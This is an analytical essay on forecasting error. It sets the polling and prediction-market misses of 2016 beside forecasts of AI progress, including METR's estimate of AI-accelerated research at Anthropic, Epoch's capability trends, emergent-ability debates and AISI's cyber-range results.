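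variance of the average = [*n s*² + *n*(*n* − 1) *r s*²] / *n*² = *s*²[*r* + (1 − *r*)/*n*]

As *n* grows, the second term in the last bracket shrinks toward zero and the first doesn't change, so the variance can never fall below *r s*². If the typical error of one forecast is 4 points and the correlation is one half, averaging five forecasts reduces the typical error to 3.1 points, and averaging a million reduces it to 2.8. At a correlation of 0.9, the average of a million forecasts is only as accurate as that of 1.1 independent ones.

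Linzer tested this after the election. He suspected that one or two bad pollsters might have spoiled his forecast, so he removed every poll from the two largest contributors, which had supplied 29% of the total. The results barely changed, as expected if most pollsters had made the same mistake. He then called for more polls, from more firms using different methods. In the formula, extra polls reduce only the second term, while new methods can reduce the first if their errors have different causes.

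The formula also applies to someone who averages the models. The 2016 models agreed about the states and differed mainly in their assumptions about polling error, so averaging them would have combined several guesses about one parameter without adding evidence about the voters.

### What the modellers said afterwards

Wang blamed his own July estimate of the shared error, which he wrote "seemed like a minor parameter at the time". He planned to stop emphasising probabilities and report margins instead, because a lead of "two percentage points, plus or minus two" makes it obvious that a race is close. He also thought critics had treated Silver unfairly, since an outcome with about a 70% chance is far from certain.

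Silver defended FiveThirtyEight's forecast by arguing that his model had rightly allowed for the many undecided voters and for polls missing in the same direction across similar states.

Linzer admitted that his forecast was wrong but maintained that no reasonable model built on those polls could have predicted a Trump victory. That is a fair defense of naming Clinton the favorite, but it doesn't explain why his model gave Trump a 12% chance when FiveThirtyEight's gave him 29%. Linzer conceded that as many as 12% of voters were still uncommitted, and that this should have made most forecasters, including him, less certain.

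The Upshot's *A 2016 Review* (Cohn, 2017) compared the estimated chance of a polling misfire to that of a missed midrange field goal in American football. A team wouldn't drop its kicker for one such miss. The comparison suits The Upshot's model, which gave Trump a 15% chance of winning, much better than a model that gave him 1%.

Later modellers allowed for more shared error. Heidemanns, Gelman and Morris (2020) extended Linzer's method for The Economist's 2020 presidential forecast by adding a polling error that similar states share. Their final forecast still gave Joe Biden about a 97% chance, because his polling lead was much larger than Clinton's had been. Biden won, but the polls had overstated his lead by more than they had overstated hers, and he carried several decisive states by less than a point. Allowing for a larger error reflects the uncertainty in the polls more accurately,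 but it does not improve the polls themselves.

### A model of AI that speeds up AI research

The AI Futures Project, the forecasting group that wrote the scenario *AI 2027*, maintains a model in which AI speeds up its own development. As AI does more of the programming and research, software improves faster, and the next gain in automation comes sooner. The group puts probability distributions on the inputs, runs the model many times and counts the outcomes, as election modellers do.

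One of the milestones is an "automated coder", an AI so useful that the leading company would rather fire its human programmers than stop using AI for coding. The model requires an estimate of the effective compute this would take, which is the computing power used in training multiplied by the efficiency of the algorithms. In August, *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead, 2026) described three ways to make this estimate: from METR's time horizons, from AI companies' revenue, and from coding uplift, which is the factor by which AI speeds up programmers.

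The authors preferred uplift and gave a simple version of the calculation. An uplift of 1 means no help, so they assumed that uplift minus 1 grows exponentially. Daniel Kokotajlo, the most bullish of the three, put present uplift at 2, the doubling time at 5 months, and the uplift of an automated coder at 20. Uplift minus 1 must then grow from 1 to 19, which takes 4.25 doublings, or 21 months, and gives an arrival date of May 2028.

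The inputs were much less certain than this arithmetic. Anthropic's staff had reported an average uplift of 4 in April, while a METR study of developers found an uplift between 1.04 and 1.2, which METR considered too low. In May, METR (2026) found that a survey in an earlier Anthropic risk report was of little use as evidence of risk, partly because of its sample size and framing. Kokotajlo chose an uplift of 2. For the doubling time, the staff surveys suggested about 3.5 months after one correction, but he chose 5, partly in deference to Eli Lifland, a co-author, and Ryan Greenblatt, a researcher at Redwood Research. This choice may well have been sensible, but it also made their errors more likely to coincide.

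The three methods gave similar dates, which Lifland and colleagues took as "a somewhat encouraging sign" that their forecasts were robust, though they said they were still very uncertain. But all three methods estimate the same quantity, which then goes into the same model. If the model is wrong about how automation affects the pace of research, the error will affect all three dates, so their agreement isn't evidence that the model is right about this. The election models agreed on 323 electors for a similar reason.

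### The surprise of November 2026

On 5 November, METR published its assessment of how much AI was accelerating research at Anthropic. Five days later, in *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) inferred from it that AI was progressing at 1.7 times its historical rate. Their August model had given a speed-up of at least that size by November a probability of under 4%, even with Kokotajlo's settings.

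Other forecasters had also expected less. Greenblatt had predicted between 1.15 and 1.3 for the year, and METR's team had not expected a substantial acceleration, according to *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026). Mowshowitz, a commentator on AI, was not surprised and pointed out that Anthropic had already estimated at least 1.5 in a document six weeks earlier.

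METR's figure is a rough estimate. METR's staff spent eleven weeks at Anthropic, interviewed about fifteen employees and reviewed internal data. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) describes the main calculation, which used Anthropic's internal version of the ECI, including unreleased models. On that measure, growth since October 2025 was 1.9 times as fast as growth between March 2024 and October 2025, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8.

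That interval assumes one method of analysis. Under other reasonable choices, the estimate ranged from 1.1 to 2.9, and it fell to 1.4 when METR included models from all developers. Overall, METR judged the speed-up to be about 2 on well-specified tasks, but would not be surprised by 1.3 or 3.

It also had to judge how much of the acceleration AI had caused. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) reports that METR was confident faster growth in training compute did not explain the acceleration. METR tentatively attributed about 80% of the current acceleration to AI, though it thought other factors had mattered more in late 2025. If the total speed-up is 1.9, AI's part is 1 + 0.8 × 0.9, or 1.72, close to the figure Lifland and colleagues used.

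| Total speed-up | AI's part if it caused 80% | AI's part if it caused 50% |
|---|---|---|
| 1.3 (METR's low figure) | 1.24 | 1.15 |
| 1.4 (all developers' models) | 1.32 | 1.20 |
| 1.9 (main estimate) | 1.72 | 1.45 |
| 3 (METR's high figure) | 2.60 | 2.00 |

Only three of the eight combinations reach 1.7. The combinations are not equally likely, but the event that the model gave a probability of under 4% may not have happened.

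### How much of the acceleration did AI cause?

The argument for a large AI contribution implies that researchers' labour has sped up about tenfold. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, reasons backwards from a doubled rate of progress. Training compute contributes part of all progress and has not accelerated, so software must be improving two to three times as fast as before. Improving software takes both researchers' labour and computing power for experiments. If the two inputs matter equally, the speed-up in labour has to be the square of the speed-up in software, or between four and nine times. Cotra raises this to about ten because good ideas get harder to find. Anthropic's staff reported a speed-up of about twelve times in informal polls.

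In *I don't expect superintelligence in 2027*, the economist Karthik Tadepalli (2026) finds such numbers implausible. Tadepalli uses a formula of Greenblatt's in which software progress is proportional to labour^0.55 × research compute^0.45. If AI made researchers 7 times faster, labour's contribution would rise by a factor of 7^0.55, or 2.9. Losing 91% of research compute would cancel that gain, so Anthropic should be willing to give up as much as 91% of its research compute to keep AI. When OpenAI asked its own researchers how much of their team's compute they would give up to have the newest AI rather than an older model, the median answer was 30%. By the same formula, this corresponds to working only about 1.3 times faster. The comparison is imperfect because the researchers would have kept the older model, which presumably helped them too.

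Tadepalli's other objection is that METR did not rule out compute for experiments as a cause of the acceleration. A company whose researchers become more productive has good reason to give them more compute. *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration* (Tadepalli, 2026) puts AI's share below 50% after accounting for this. Outsiders cannot settle the question, because the evidence Anthropic withheld includes METR's reasons for attributing most of the current acceleration to AI.

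The uncertainty matters for policy as well as for scoring forecasts. Anthropic's safety policy sets a threshold at progress twice as fast as it was before AI contributed much to research, if automation is plausibly the cause. Cotra reads METR's report as showing that Anthropic has already crossed this threshold, while Anthropic says it may do so imminently. The main estimate is 1.9, with an interval of 1.5 to 2.8, so the data are compatible with both positions, much as the polls in a close state are compatible with either candidate winning. A companion review, METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), found it plausible that Anthropic's July models had already crossed a separate early-warning threshold.

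### Doubt inside a model and doubt about it

Lifland and colleagues examined both wrong parameter values and wrong assumptions in the model's structure, but called the analysis highly preliminary and reached no strong conclusion. The uplift figures are one clue to what went wrong. In April, Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* gave Greenblatt's estimate that making staff 4 times faster at everything would speed up AI progress by a factor of about 1.75, which he then thought very unlikely. In Kokotajlo's simple calculation, coding uplift rises from 2 in August to only about 2.5 in November. So if METR is right, Lifland and colleagues probably discounted the staff's reports too heavily, but if Tadepalli is right, the discount was sound and METR's attribution is wrong.

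When a model gives an event a probability of under 4%, that figure covers only the possibilities the modeller built into it. Suppose a model gives an event 1%, but its author thinks there is a 10% chance that the model is badly flawed, in which case the event's probability is 50%. The overall probability is then 0.9 × 1% + 0.1 × 50%, or 5.9%, most of which comes from the possible flaw. For a model that gives 4%, the same doubt raises the total to 8.6%, and if the event then happens, the chance that the model was flawed rises from 10% to 58%.

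Wang's 99% lacked this kind of allowance. The AI Futures Project does better in one respect, because its authors also publish "all-things-considered" forecasts for their milestones, which can differ from the model's. The figure of under 4% came from the model alone. It is weaker evidence against the model than it looks, because the authors chose the 1.7 mark after seeing METR's report. Even if a model is perfectly calibrated, about one result in twelve will fall in the top or bottom 4% of its predicted range.

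The resemblance to 2016 is clearer in how the authors updated their forecast. They kept the model and its parameter distributions, discarded the runs that did not match a speed-up of 1.7, and used the rest to forecast that AI would surpass the best human researchers by early 2027. Filtering the runs on a single value assumes that the model's structure is right and that METR's figure is accurate. But the figure is noisy, and anyone who trusted the August model would suspect that 1.7 was too high. If the figure is accurate, it gives new reasons to doubt the model.

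In an election model with independent errors, the same procedure would keep the simulations in which Trump won through several unrelated polling errors. Those runs would not reveal that the polls shared a fault, and would give the wrong odds for every state still to report. Lifland and colleagues also tried several simpler extrapolations, which gave dates between mid-2027 and mid-2028. In their median filtered run, AI in September 2026 already chose research directions as well as a median human researcher, which people inside the companies could check.

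## Fundamentals models and trend extrapolation: when the past stops being a guide

Polls and AI evaluations measure the present. Fundamentals models instead predict an election mainly from how people voted under similar conditions in the past. This protects them from unrepresentative samples, but not from changes in how voters behave. Forecasters who expect AI progress to continue at its past rate also assume that past patterns will hold.

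### One equation for 2016

The political scientist Alan Abramowitz's Time for Change model needs three facts, all of them known about three months before an American presidential election. With rounded weights, it is

V = 47.4 + 0.1 × A + 0.5 × G + 4 × F

V is the predicted percentage of the two-party vote for the president's party. A is the president's net approval at midyear (the percentage of people who approve minus the percentage who disapprove). G is the economy's annualised growth rate in the second quarter. F is 1 if the party has held the White House for only one term and 0 if it has held it longer. Abramowitz (2016) describes the weights on A, G and F as just over a tenth, just over a half and more than four, and 47.4 is the constant that reproduces his forecast.

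In the summer of 2016, Barack Obama's net approval was +6, growth was 1.2%, and Clinton was seeking a third consecutive Democratic term. Her predicted share was 47.4%, plus 0.6 points for approval, 0.6 for growth, and nothing for time in office. That gave her 48.6% and Trump 51.4%. The Democrats' time in office hurt her most, because the same approval and growth after a single Democratic term would have given her about 53%. The economy would have had to grow eight percentage points faster to make up those four points through growth alone.

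Abramowitz put the chance of a Republican victory at 66%. He had tested the model on the seven elections from 1988 to 2012, predicting each from earlier elections only, and it had missed by 2.2 points on average. If the errors follow a bell curve, that average corresponds to a standard deviation of about 2.8 points, which gives the Republican, with a predicted 51.4% of the vote, a 69% chance of winning. Clinton got 51.1%, so the model missed by 2.5 points, which was close to its average error but enough to make its prediction of the popular vote winner wrong.

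Abramowitz doubted the forecast when he published it. The equation assumes that both parties nominate mainstream candidates who can unite them, and that the two campaigns are about equally good. He thought Trump's nomination broke both assumptions and would cost the Republicans several points, and he wrote that Clinton was probably a strong favourite. He was about right on the vote, since Trump finished 2.5 points below the equation's figure, but the equation was a better guide than his judgment to who would become president.

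### What seventeen elections can support

The model's weights come from the 17 elections between 1948 and 2012. The penalty for a long spell in office depends on even fewer, because the party in power sought a third or later consecutive term in only nine of them. It won the popular vote in three of those nine. If its chance of winning the popular vote was the same each time, a 95% interval for that chance runs from 7% to 70%.

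The equation accounts for about 90% of the variation in the vote across the 17 elections it was fitted to. A close fit to so few cases is easy to find by searching. If a modeller tries 20 predictors that have nothing to do with elections, the chance that at least one passes the usual 5% test of significance is 1 − 0.95^20, or 64%, and there are 1,140 ways to choose three predictors out of 20. Abramowitz had sensible reasons for choosing his three, and his test on later elections is some protection against a lucky fit. But other modellers had sensible reasons for other choices. Norpoth (2016), in *Primary Model Predicts Trump Victory*, used the candidates' performance in the primaries, where parties choose their nominees. Graefe (2016), in *Issue-handling beats leadership*, used voters' views of who would handle the issues better and who was the stronger leader, and predicted that Clinton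 would win.

The journal *PS: Political Science & Politics* published a symposium of academic forecasts in October 2016, including Norpoth's and Abramowitz's. Clinton's predicted share ranged from 47.5% to nearly 53%, with a median of about 51%, almost exactly what she received. Tien and Lewis-Beck reasonably called it a good year for modellers. The median did well because the models missed in both directions, whereas the state polls had mostly missed in one. But the forecasts spanned more than five points, which is wider than the gap between the parties in most recent elections, so someone who had to choose one model in advance could have ended up predicting either winner.

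Models of this kind have also erred together. *National Conditions, Trial-heat Polls, and the 2016 Election* (2016), from the same symposium, reports that most models vastly overestimated Al Gore's share in 2000, especially those that didn't use polls. It attributes the error to Gore distancing himself from the Clinton administration's economic record. Abramowitz similarly attributes his misses in 1988 and 2000 to poor campaigns. These explanations may be right, but a modeller can find one after any miss, and an equation fitted to 17 elections cannot account for them in advance.

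Even a perfect forecast of the national vote in 2016 would have pointed to the wrong president. If Clinton's share had risen equally everywhere, she would have needed about 51.5% of the two-party vote to carry Michigan, Wisconsin and Pennsylvania. Abramowitz could correctly say in August 2016 that his model had predicted the popular-vote winner in every election since 1988, but those winners included Gore, who lost the presidency. In a later article for Sabato's Crystal Ball, Abramowitz described the 2016 forecast as an early indication that Trump could win. That is fair, but the model did not forecast results in the three states that made the difference.

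### The late swing to Remain

The United Kingdom had held only two nationwide referendums before 2016, too few to fit a forecasting equation. Forecasters instead relied on the pattern that support for change usually falls during referendum campaigns, which would have helped Remain in June 2016.

A small assumption of this kind can have a large effect. Suppose the polls show the two sides level, and the typical error in a side's share is three points. Remain then has a 50% chance of winning, but adding an expected late swing of two points towards Remain raises that to 75%. Number Cruncher Politics, a British polling-analysis site, built such a swing into a more elaborate model and gave Leave a 25% chance.

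Whether the swing took place is still debatable. Number Cruncher Politics' *Referendum reflection* (2016) maintained that it did. Remain gained ground across the polls in the last ten days, and both polls published on referendum day showed it gaining another point or two. The site attributed its error to its starting point, a polling average that overstated Remain's share by 3.3 points. Over the whole campaign, however, Fisher's figures showed that opinion had moved towards Leave.

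Remain's gains in the final polls are also weak evidence that voters changed their minds, because the pollsters' late changes of method alone added about two points. Number Cruncher Politics was confident that polls that get the level of support wrong still get the direction of change right. That holds only if the pollsters keep their methods and the same kinds of people keep answering. If Remain gained a point or two on the day, it must have begun the day at 46% or 47%, and the final polls were off by even more than their gap from the result.

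### A bend in the capability trend

Trend extrapolation often does about as well as human forecasters of AI, but it also relies on few observations. Epoch AI tracked the record score on its Capabilities Index (ECI) from December 2021 to December 2025, and only 17 models set a record. Abramowitz's equation is based on the same number of elections. Two straight lines that met in April 2024 fitted the records better than one. The record rose by 8.3 points a year before that date and 15.5 points a year after it.

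The statistical evidence for a bend is good but not overwhelming. Epoch's comparison favours two lines over one by a factor of 5.7. Someone who initially thought the two equally likely should become 85% confident in the bend, and someone who started at five to one against it should end up near even odds. When Epoch repeated the fit on resampled data, the 90% range for the speed-up was 1.3 to 3.1 times, and the date of the bend ranged from March 2023 to August 2024.

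Epoch AI associates the acceleration with reasoning models, which write out intermediate steps before they answer. But OpenAI released the first two, o1-preview and o1-mini, in September 2024, after the end of that range. The mismatch probably arose because Epoch required its two trend lines to meet. In a later analysis, with data up to September 2026, it dropped that requirement and fitted separate lines to reasoning and non-reasoning models. The reasoning line rises by 14 points a year and the non-reasoning line by 6. On the day the first reasoning models came out, their line was 4.7 points above the other. The lines cross in February 2024 if extended backwards, so forcing them to meet puts the bend months before the release of the models that caused it.

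By this measure AI did have a discontinuity in 2024, equal to about nine months of progress at the old rate. In September the better of the two new models, o1-mini, scored 136.6, which was still within Epoch's 90% interval for the old trend (upper limit 137.7). In December OpenAI's o1 scored 142.7, well above the upper limit of 139.2. A forecaster comparing these scores with the old trend could therefore have spotted the break by December, but not in September, though they would have had less data than Epoch later used to draw the interval.

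The faster growth that followed mattered more than the jump. A forecaster who kept extending the trend line for non-reasoning models would have expected a record of about 146 by November 2026. The actual record was 174. The 28-point difference is more than four years of progress at the rate the forecast assumed.

### Choosing a curve

Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (April 2026) compares eight ways to extend a trend, from a single straight line to a hyperbola that reaches infinity on a finite date. A more flexible curve can always be made to fit old data, so Epoch tested the curves on data it had not used to fit them. For the ECI, it fitted each curve to results up to June 2024 and measured how far the curve missed later results. It then added one more result, refitted the curves, and repeated the process to the end of the series. The main comparison used errors over the six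 months after each cutoff.

Separate lines for reasoning and non-reasoning models did best on three of four measures: the ECI, METR's time horizons (on a logarithmic scale) and an index of mathematics benchmarks. A single straight line did best on the fourth, WeirdML. WeirdML tests models on machine-learning tasks with only five attempts and no outside tools, a setting companies have not focused on in training. It also has only about a year of results from before reasoning models, which makes a bend hard to detect.

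Using the winning pair of lines requires knowing that models will divide into reasoning and non-reasoning kinds and that the division will matter, which no forecaster knew in June 2024. Epoch's test therefore shows how to extrapolate once a break has happened, but provides little evidence about whether anyone could have foreseen it. Several smoothly accelerating curves did nearly as well, and Epoch concluded that it could not determine a precise growth rate. Those curves give almost the same forecasts over six months but very different ones over five years.

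The next test of the trend came on 9 November 2026, when Anthropic released Claude Fable 5.2. Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026) reported in *The Epoch Brief* that it scored 174. They noted that AI's contribution to AI research could be speeding up progress, but that this was a single data point. The reasoning line, extended to that date, gives a score of 167.9, with a 90% interval from 164.4 to 173.9. The model's score is therefore about five months ahead of the line and at the very top edge of the interval. Epoch had also changed its scoring method, which moved scores by about a point on average. Even if the trend had not changed, about one new record in 20 should land above such an interval.

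### Equal gains in ability, unequal gains in score

Epoch extrapolates an index because percentage scores on a single benchmark rarely follow a straight line. The usual model of test results treats each AI model as having an ability θ and each question as having a difficulty *b*. The probability of a correct answer is then

P = 1 / (1 + e^(−*a*(θ − *b*)))

The number *a* measures how sharply the question separates weak models from strong ones. The table sets *a* to 1 and raises ability in equal steps. The last column shows the chance of ten correct answers in a row, assuming the answers are independent.

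| Ability minus difficulty | One answer correct | Ten correct in a row |
|---|---|---|
| −4 | 2% | 0% |
| −2 | 12% | 0% |
| 0 | 50% | 0.1% |
| 2 | 88% | 28% |
| 4 | 98% | 83% |
| 6 | 99.8% | 98% |

Each row adds the same amount of ability, but the gains in the middle column are 10, 38, 38, 10 and 2 percentage points. Someone who extrapolated from the first two rows would expect slow progress for a long time, while extrapolating from the third and fourth would soon predict a score above 100%. A benchmark with questions of many difficulties has a smoother curve than a test that consists of one long task, because models begin to pass some questions while they still fail others.

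### The dispute over emergent abilities

This arithmetic was central to an argument among AI researchers in 2022 and 2023. *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models* (Wei, Tay and colleagues, 2022) called an ability emergent if smaller models lack it and larger ones have it, so it could not be predicted by extrapolating from the smaller models. On short arithmetic problems, for example, OpenAI's GPT-3 models scored close to zero until they reached about 13 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model), and then improved abruptly. If dangerous abilities could appear the same way, tests on small models would give no warning.

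Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo (2023) replied in *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?* that the choice of scoring rule had produced the jumps. An exact-match rule gives no credit for a sum with one wrong digit, so it behaves like the last column of the table. When they scored arithmetic by how much of the answer was wrong, the same family of models improved smoothly. They also found that over 92% of the emergent abilities reported on BIG-Bench, a large collection of tasks, appeared under two scoring rules, neither of which gives partial credit.

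That explains the shape of the curves, but the forecasting problem remains. A customer who needs the correct total gains nothing from nine right digits out of ten. To predict when the total will be correct, a forecaster has to know how fast the smooth score is rising and how it translates into the exact score. That translation is easy to calculate when the digits are independent, but hard for most real work.

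Later research supported parts of both positions. *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective* (Du et al., 2024) found that on some tasks, models did no better than guessing until their prediction error in training fell below a certain value, even when the scoring gave partial credit. *Predicting Emergent Capabilities by Finetuning* (Snell et al., 2024) found that an ability appeared earlier when small models got extra training on the task. In some cases, this let researchers predict whether a model trained with up to four times as much computing power would have the ability. So researchers can foresee some jumps if they choose the right task and run the experiment beforehand.

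### How often trends break

A forecaster with no theory of AI could still ask how often technological trends have jumped in the past. AI Impacts, a research group, investigated this by calculating how many years each jump would have taken at the old rate, then subtracting the years it actually took. Its *Methodology for discontinuous progress investigation* gives the example of a quantity that stood at 600 and was rising by two units a year, then reached 800 five years later. At the old rate, that increase would have taken 100 years, so the discontinuity is 95 years.

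AI Impacts' *Discontinuous progress investigation* covers 38 trends from 21 case studies. Twenty of the trends had at least one jump equal to ten or more years of progress, and 15 had one equal to a century or more. Many of these jumps came from sparse or doubtful records. *Discontinuous progress in history* (Grace, 2020) counts only events that clearly departed from the earlier trend. It finds ten worth over a century of progress, including the first nuclear weapons and the *Great Eastern*, a steamship far larger than any before it, and five more worth over a decade.

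AI Impacts looked for cases that seemed likely to contain discontinuities, so 20 out of 38 is closer to an upper limit on the chance that a typical trend will jump. That fraction also covers the whole length of each record, which in some cases is centuries. A trend that jumps once in 200 years has only a 0.5% chance of jumping in any given year. The size of a discontinuity also depends on a judgment about the earlier rate of progress. If the quantity in the example had recently been rising by 20 units a year, the same leap to 800 would be a discontinuity of only five years, too small for AI Impacts to count.

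A larger obstacle to applying these figures to AI is that AI's normal rate of progress is already very fast. At 14 points a year, a ten-year discontinuity on the ECI would require one model to land 140 points above the trend. The whole advance from GPT-4 in March 2023 to Claude Fable 5.2, three and a half years later, was about 48 points, so a model could land that far above the trend and still not meet AI Impacts' standard. The jumps that matter for AI are those equal to a few months of progress, and the historical record contains almost no evidence of how common they are.

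### Tasks that no model can do yet

Extrapolation is hardest when every past score is zero. Erdil (2025), in *What AI can currently do is not the story*, argues that it works well for tasks AI can already do at some minimal level and badly for the rest. His example is a 2016 table of what AI could and couldn't do, which doesn't include programming, mathematics or answering questions. Extrapolating from the abilities in that table would have missed most of what made AI important by 2025.

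Erdil prefers to reason from the resources a human brain needs, which makes his method closer to a fundamentals model. He thinks AI developers already have enough computing power and, for most tasks, enough data to match the brain, and lack only a good enough learning algorithm. He estimates that developers had already used 10^26 to 10^30 operations, and he derives an upper limit of 10^45 from evolution. He assumes that the total computation required to find the algorithm is equally likely to be at any order of magnitude between the two. Starting from 10^30, a thousandfold increase in cumulative computation by 2030 would cover three of the remaining 15 orders of magnitude, which gives a 20% chance of success. Erdil halves this to 10% to allow for errors in the model, then says the true figure should be significantly higher than that because developers have shortcuts that evolution lacked.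 Unlike a trend line fitted to a series of zeros, the calculation allows for an abrupt arrival. But the result depends almost entirely on the assumed range, which nobody has the data to check.

A test of hacking ability shows the same difficulty on a smaller scale. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, has them try to break into simulated computer networks called cyber ranges. Its earlier ranges had a planted weak route for the models to find. The hardest range, Zero Energy, has stronger security and no planted route. According to AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026), OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, released in July, failed every attempt, while its successor GPT-6 Astra succeeded in all 11 runs it completed. A true success rate below 76% is therefore unlikely for GPT-6 Astra.

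The test was easier than a real attack because AISI had turned off the models' safeguards and nobody was defending the network. Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026) adds that a setup error gave the models more internal access than AISI intended. It also says that GPT-5.6 Sol might have succeeded with more time or different prompting.

The same two models were much closer together on other tests. *Assessing GPT-6 Astra*, by Irregular, a company that tests AI models' hacking ability, compares them on FrontierCyber and CyScenarioBench. FrontierCyber is a set of graded challenges involving real software and hardware, while CyScenarioBench tests whole attacks.

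| Test | GPT-5.6 Sol | GPT-6 Astra |
|---|---|---|
| ECI | 161 | 169 |
| CyScenarioBench | 27% | 59% |
| FrontierCyber, easy | 14% | 63% |
| FrontierCyber, medium | 15% | 30% |
| FrontierCyber, hard | 17% | 39% |
| FrontierCyber, elite | 0% | 0% |
| Zero Energy, completed runs | 0% | 100% |

On the ECI, the trend through earlier models predicted a model about as capable as GPT-6 Astra. Astra's score of 169 is inside Epoch's 90% interval for any date between August and the end of 2026. On Zero Energy, though, that ordinary gain separated a model that never succeeded from one that always did. An accurate forecast of the ECI can leave open whether a model will succeed at a particular task, much as an accurate forecast of the national vote can leave open who will win Wisconsin.

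AISI's own trend, which tracks models' 80% time horizons on hacking tasks, was closer to the subject. *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* reports that AISI's estimate of the doubling time fell from eight months in November 2025 to 4.7 months in February 2026. Time horizons would grow 2.8-fold in a year at the first rate and 5.9-fold at the second. Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 then exceeded even the faster trend. AISI warned that this evidence could not show when AI would reach any particular threshold.

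Extrapolating the trend could still have given a useful warning about Zero Energy. AISI took five months to build the range, and at a doubling time of 4.7 months, the length of tasks that models could handle would have doubled before it was ready. A range designed to be just too hard for the models available when work began would probably have been within reach of those available when it finished. Yet AISI's chief executive, Henry de Zoete, wrote afterwards that "we expected this range to hold for a lot longer" (quoted in Constantin, 2026, *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours*).

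To turn the trend into a forecast, AISI would have needed to know how hard Zero Energy was, but it could not even quantify how much harder it was than the earlier ranges. GPT-5.6 Sol's failures showed only that the range was probably beyond a model with an ECI of 161. Suppose a forecaster had thought the required score equally likely to be anywhere from 161 to 185. A model at 169, the score implied by the trend, would then have had a one-in-three chance of success (8 out of 24 points), roughly what FiveThirtyEight gave Trump. With an upper limit of 241, the chance would have been one in ten, and the forecaster would have had to guess the limit.

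Partial credit can reduce the guesswork. One of AISI's earlier ranges, The Last Ones, has 32 steps, and AISI records how many each model completes on average. A model that gets stuck after step 20 has failed the range, but its step count shows how much remains. Zero Energy has no planted route, so there were no predefined steps to count.

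## Prediction markets: what prices know and what they repeat

People can bet on when the first success will come even if every result so far is zero, which leaves no trend to extrapolate. A prediction market doesn't need an equation or a run of similar past cases. Traders can use polls, models, rumours or their own research, and anyone who thinks the price is wrong can profit by correcting it. Asterisk's *Are prediction markets good for anything* (2026) traces the theory to the economist Friedrich Hayek, who argued in 1945 that prices combine scattered knowledge better than a central planner could.

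### How bets become a probability

If a contract that pays £1 when Remain wins costs 75p, someone who thinks Remain has an 85% chance expects to gain 10p by buying it. Someone who puts the chance at 60% expects to gain 15p by buying the opposite contract, which costs 25p and pays £1 if Leave wins. Demand for either contract raises its price until the bets on the two sides match.

The resulting price need not equal the traders' average belief. Suppose they all stake the same sum on whichever side looks underpriced. At 75p, 100 Remain contracts cost £75 and the 100 opposing contracts cost £25, so the bets match only if three-quarters of the money backs Remain. Because the stakes are equal, this means that 75% of traders put the chance of Remain above 75% and the rest put it below. Their average belief could be as low as 56% or as high as 94%. *The behaviour of betting and currency markets*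 (Auld and Linton, 2017) cites the economist Charles Manski for the general result that, at a price of *P*, the average belief lies between *P*² and 2*P* − *P*².

A market price is a good probability estimate only if some traders have good information and enough money to move the price when the others are wrong. Their information must also come from different sources. If a thousand traders have all read the same polls, they add nothing to those polls, and the price will contain the polls' error.

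### Prices on polling day

On the eve of the referendum, markets and bookmakers gave Remain a 73–77% chance, and its odds improved on voting day. *Brexit Shows Betting Markets Are Not a Silver Bullet* (Slade, 2016) reports that Betfair, an exchange where customers bet against each other, had Remain at 88% shortly before the polls closed. An hour later, the bookmaker Ladbrokes put the odds against Leave at 12 to 1, which implies that Leave had a chance below 8%.

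Other figures for the same evening differ, but all made Remain the clear favourite. PredictIt had Leave at 16% when the polls closed, according to Egypt Independent's *Brexit baffled punters, pundits and fund managers to the very end*, while Betfair's own figure for Remain at that point was 94%. Auld and Linton found spread bets from just after the close that put Leave between 11% and 38%, with an average of 25%.

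YouGov argued afterwards that bettors had no special knowledge and could not have had any, because polls are the only primary evidence about a campaign, and that the odds simply followed the consensus. This is nearly right, since nobody could know the result of a secret ballot of 33 million people in advance. But bettors were much more confident than the polls justified, so they were not just repeating them.

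YouGov's poll on the day of the referendum had Leave at 48.4%, so Leave would win if the poll understated its share by more than 1.6 points.

| Typical error in Leave's share (standard deviation) | Chance that Leave wins |
|---|---|
| 1.4 points | 12% |
| 2.4 points | 25% |
| 2.7 points (polls in the last six general elections) | 27% |
| 5 points (Auld and Linton's cautious assumption) | 37% |

A price of 88% for Remain therefore made sense only if the polls were about twice as accurate as in recent general elections. In a one-off referendum, they were probably less accurate than that.

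Egypt Independent reported one explanation from two anonymous gambling analysts, that Remain's supporters were richer and placed bigger bets. The price depends on how much money is bet on each side, so if equal numbers bet on each side but Remain's backers stake three times as much, the price of Remain is 75p. In theory, better-informed traders should notice and bet the other way, but they need the money and the confidence to do it.

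Ladbrokes defended itself by saying that an outsider sometimes wins. David Rothschild, who ran the odds aggregator PredictWise, argued that a one-off referendum should not change anyone's view of how markets handle regular elections. A single result can't refute either argument. The prices on referendum night are a better test, because by then traders had facts to respond to.

### Referendum night

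The 382 voting areas declared their results at different times. Before the vote, Chris Hanretty had published an expected result for nearly all of them, and the financial news service Bloomberg had reported his work, so a trader could compare each result with the expected one. If Leave did better than expected in all of the first dozen areas, it had probably done so in the areas still counting too.

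How much each result improves the forecast for the remaining areas depends on the correlation between the areas' errors, which Auld and Linton estimated at 0.29 from earlier general elections. They built a model that began with Leave at 48.4%, allowed for a five-point error, and updated after each declaration. It reached 95% confidence in a Leave victory at 1:45 a.m., after 16 results, and 99% at 2:05 a.m., after 34. Betfair's price did not imply 99% until 4:21 a.m., 18 minutes before the BBC projected that Leave had won. On average over the night, Betfair was 113 minutes behind the model, and the pound, which traders expected to fall if Leave won, was 185 minutes behind.

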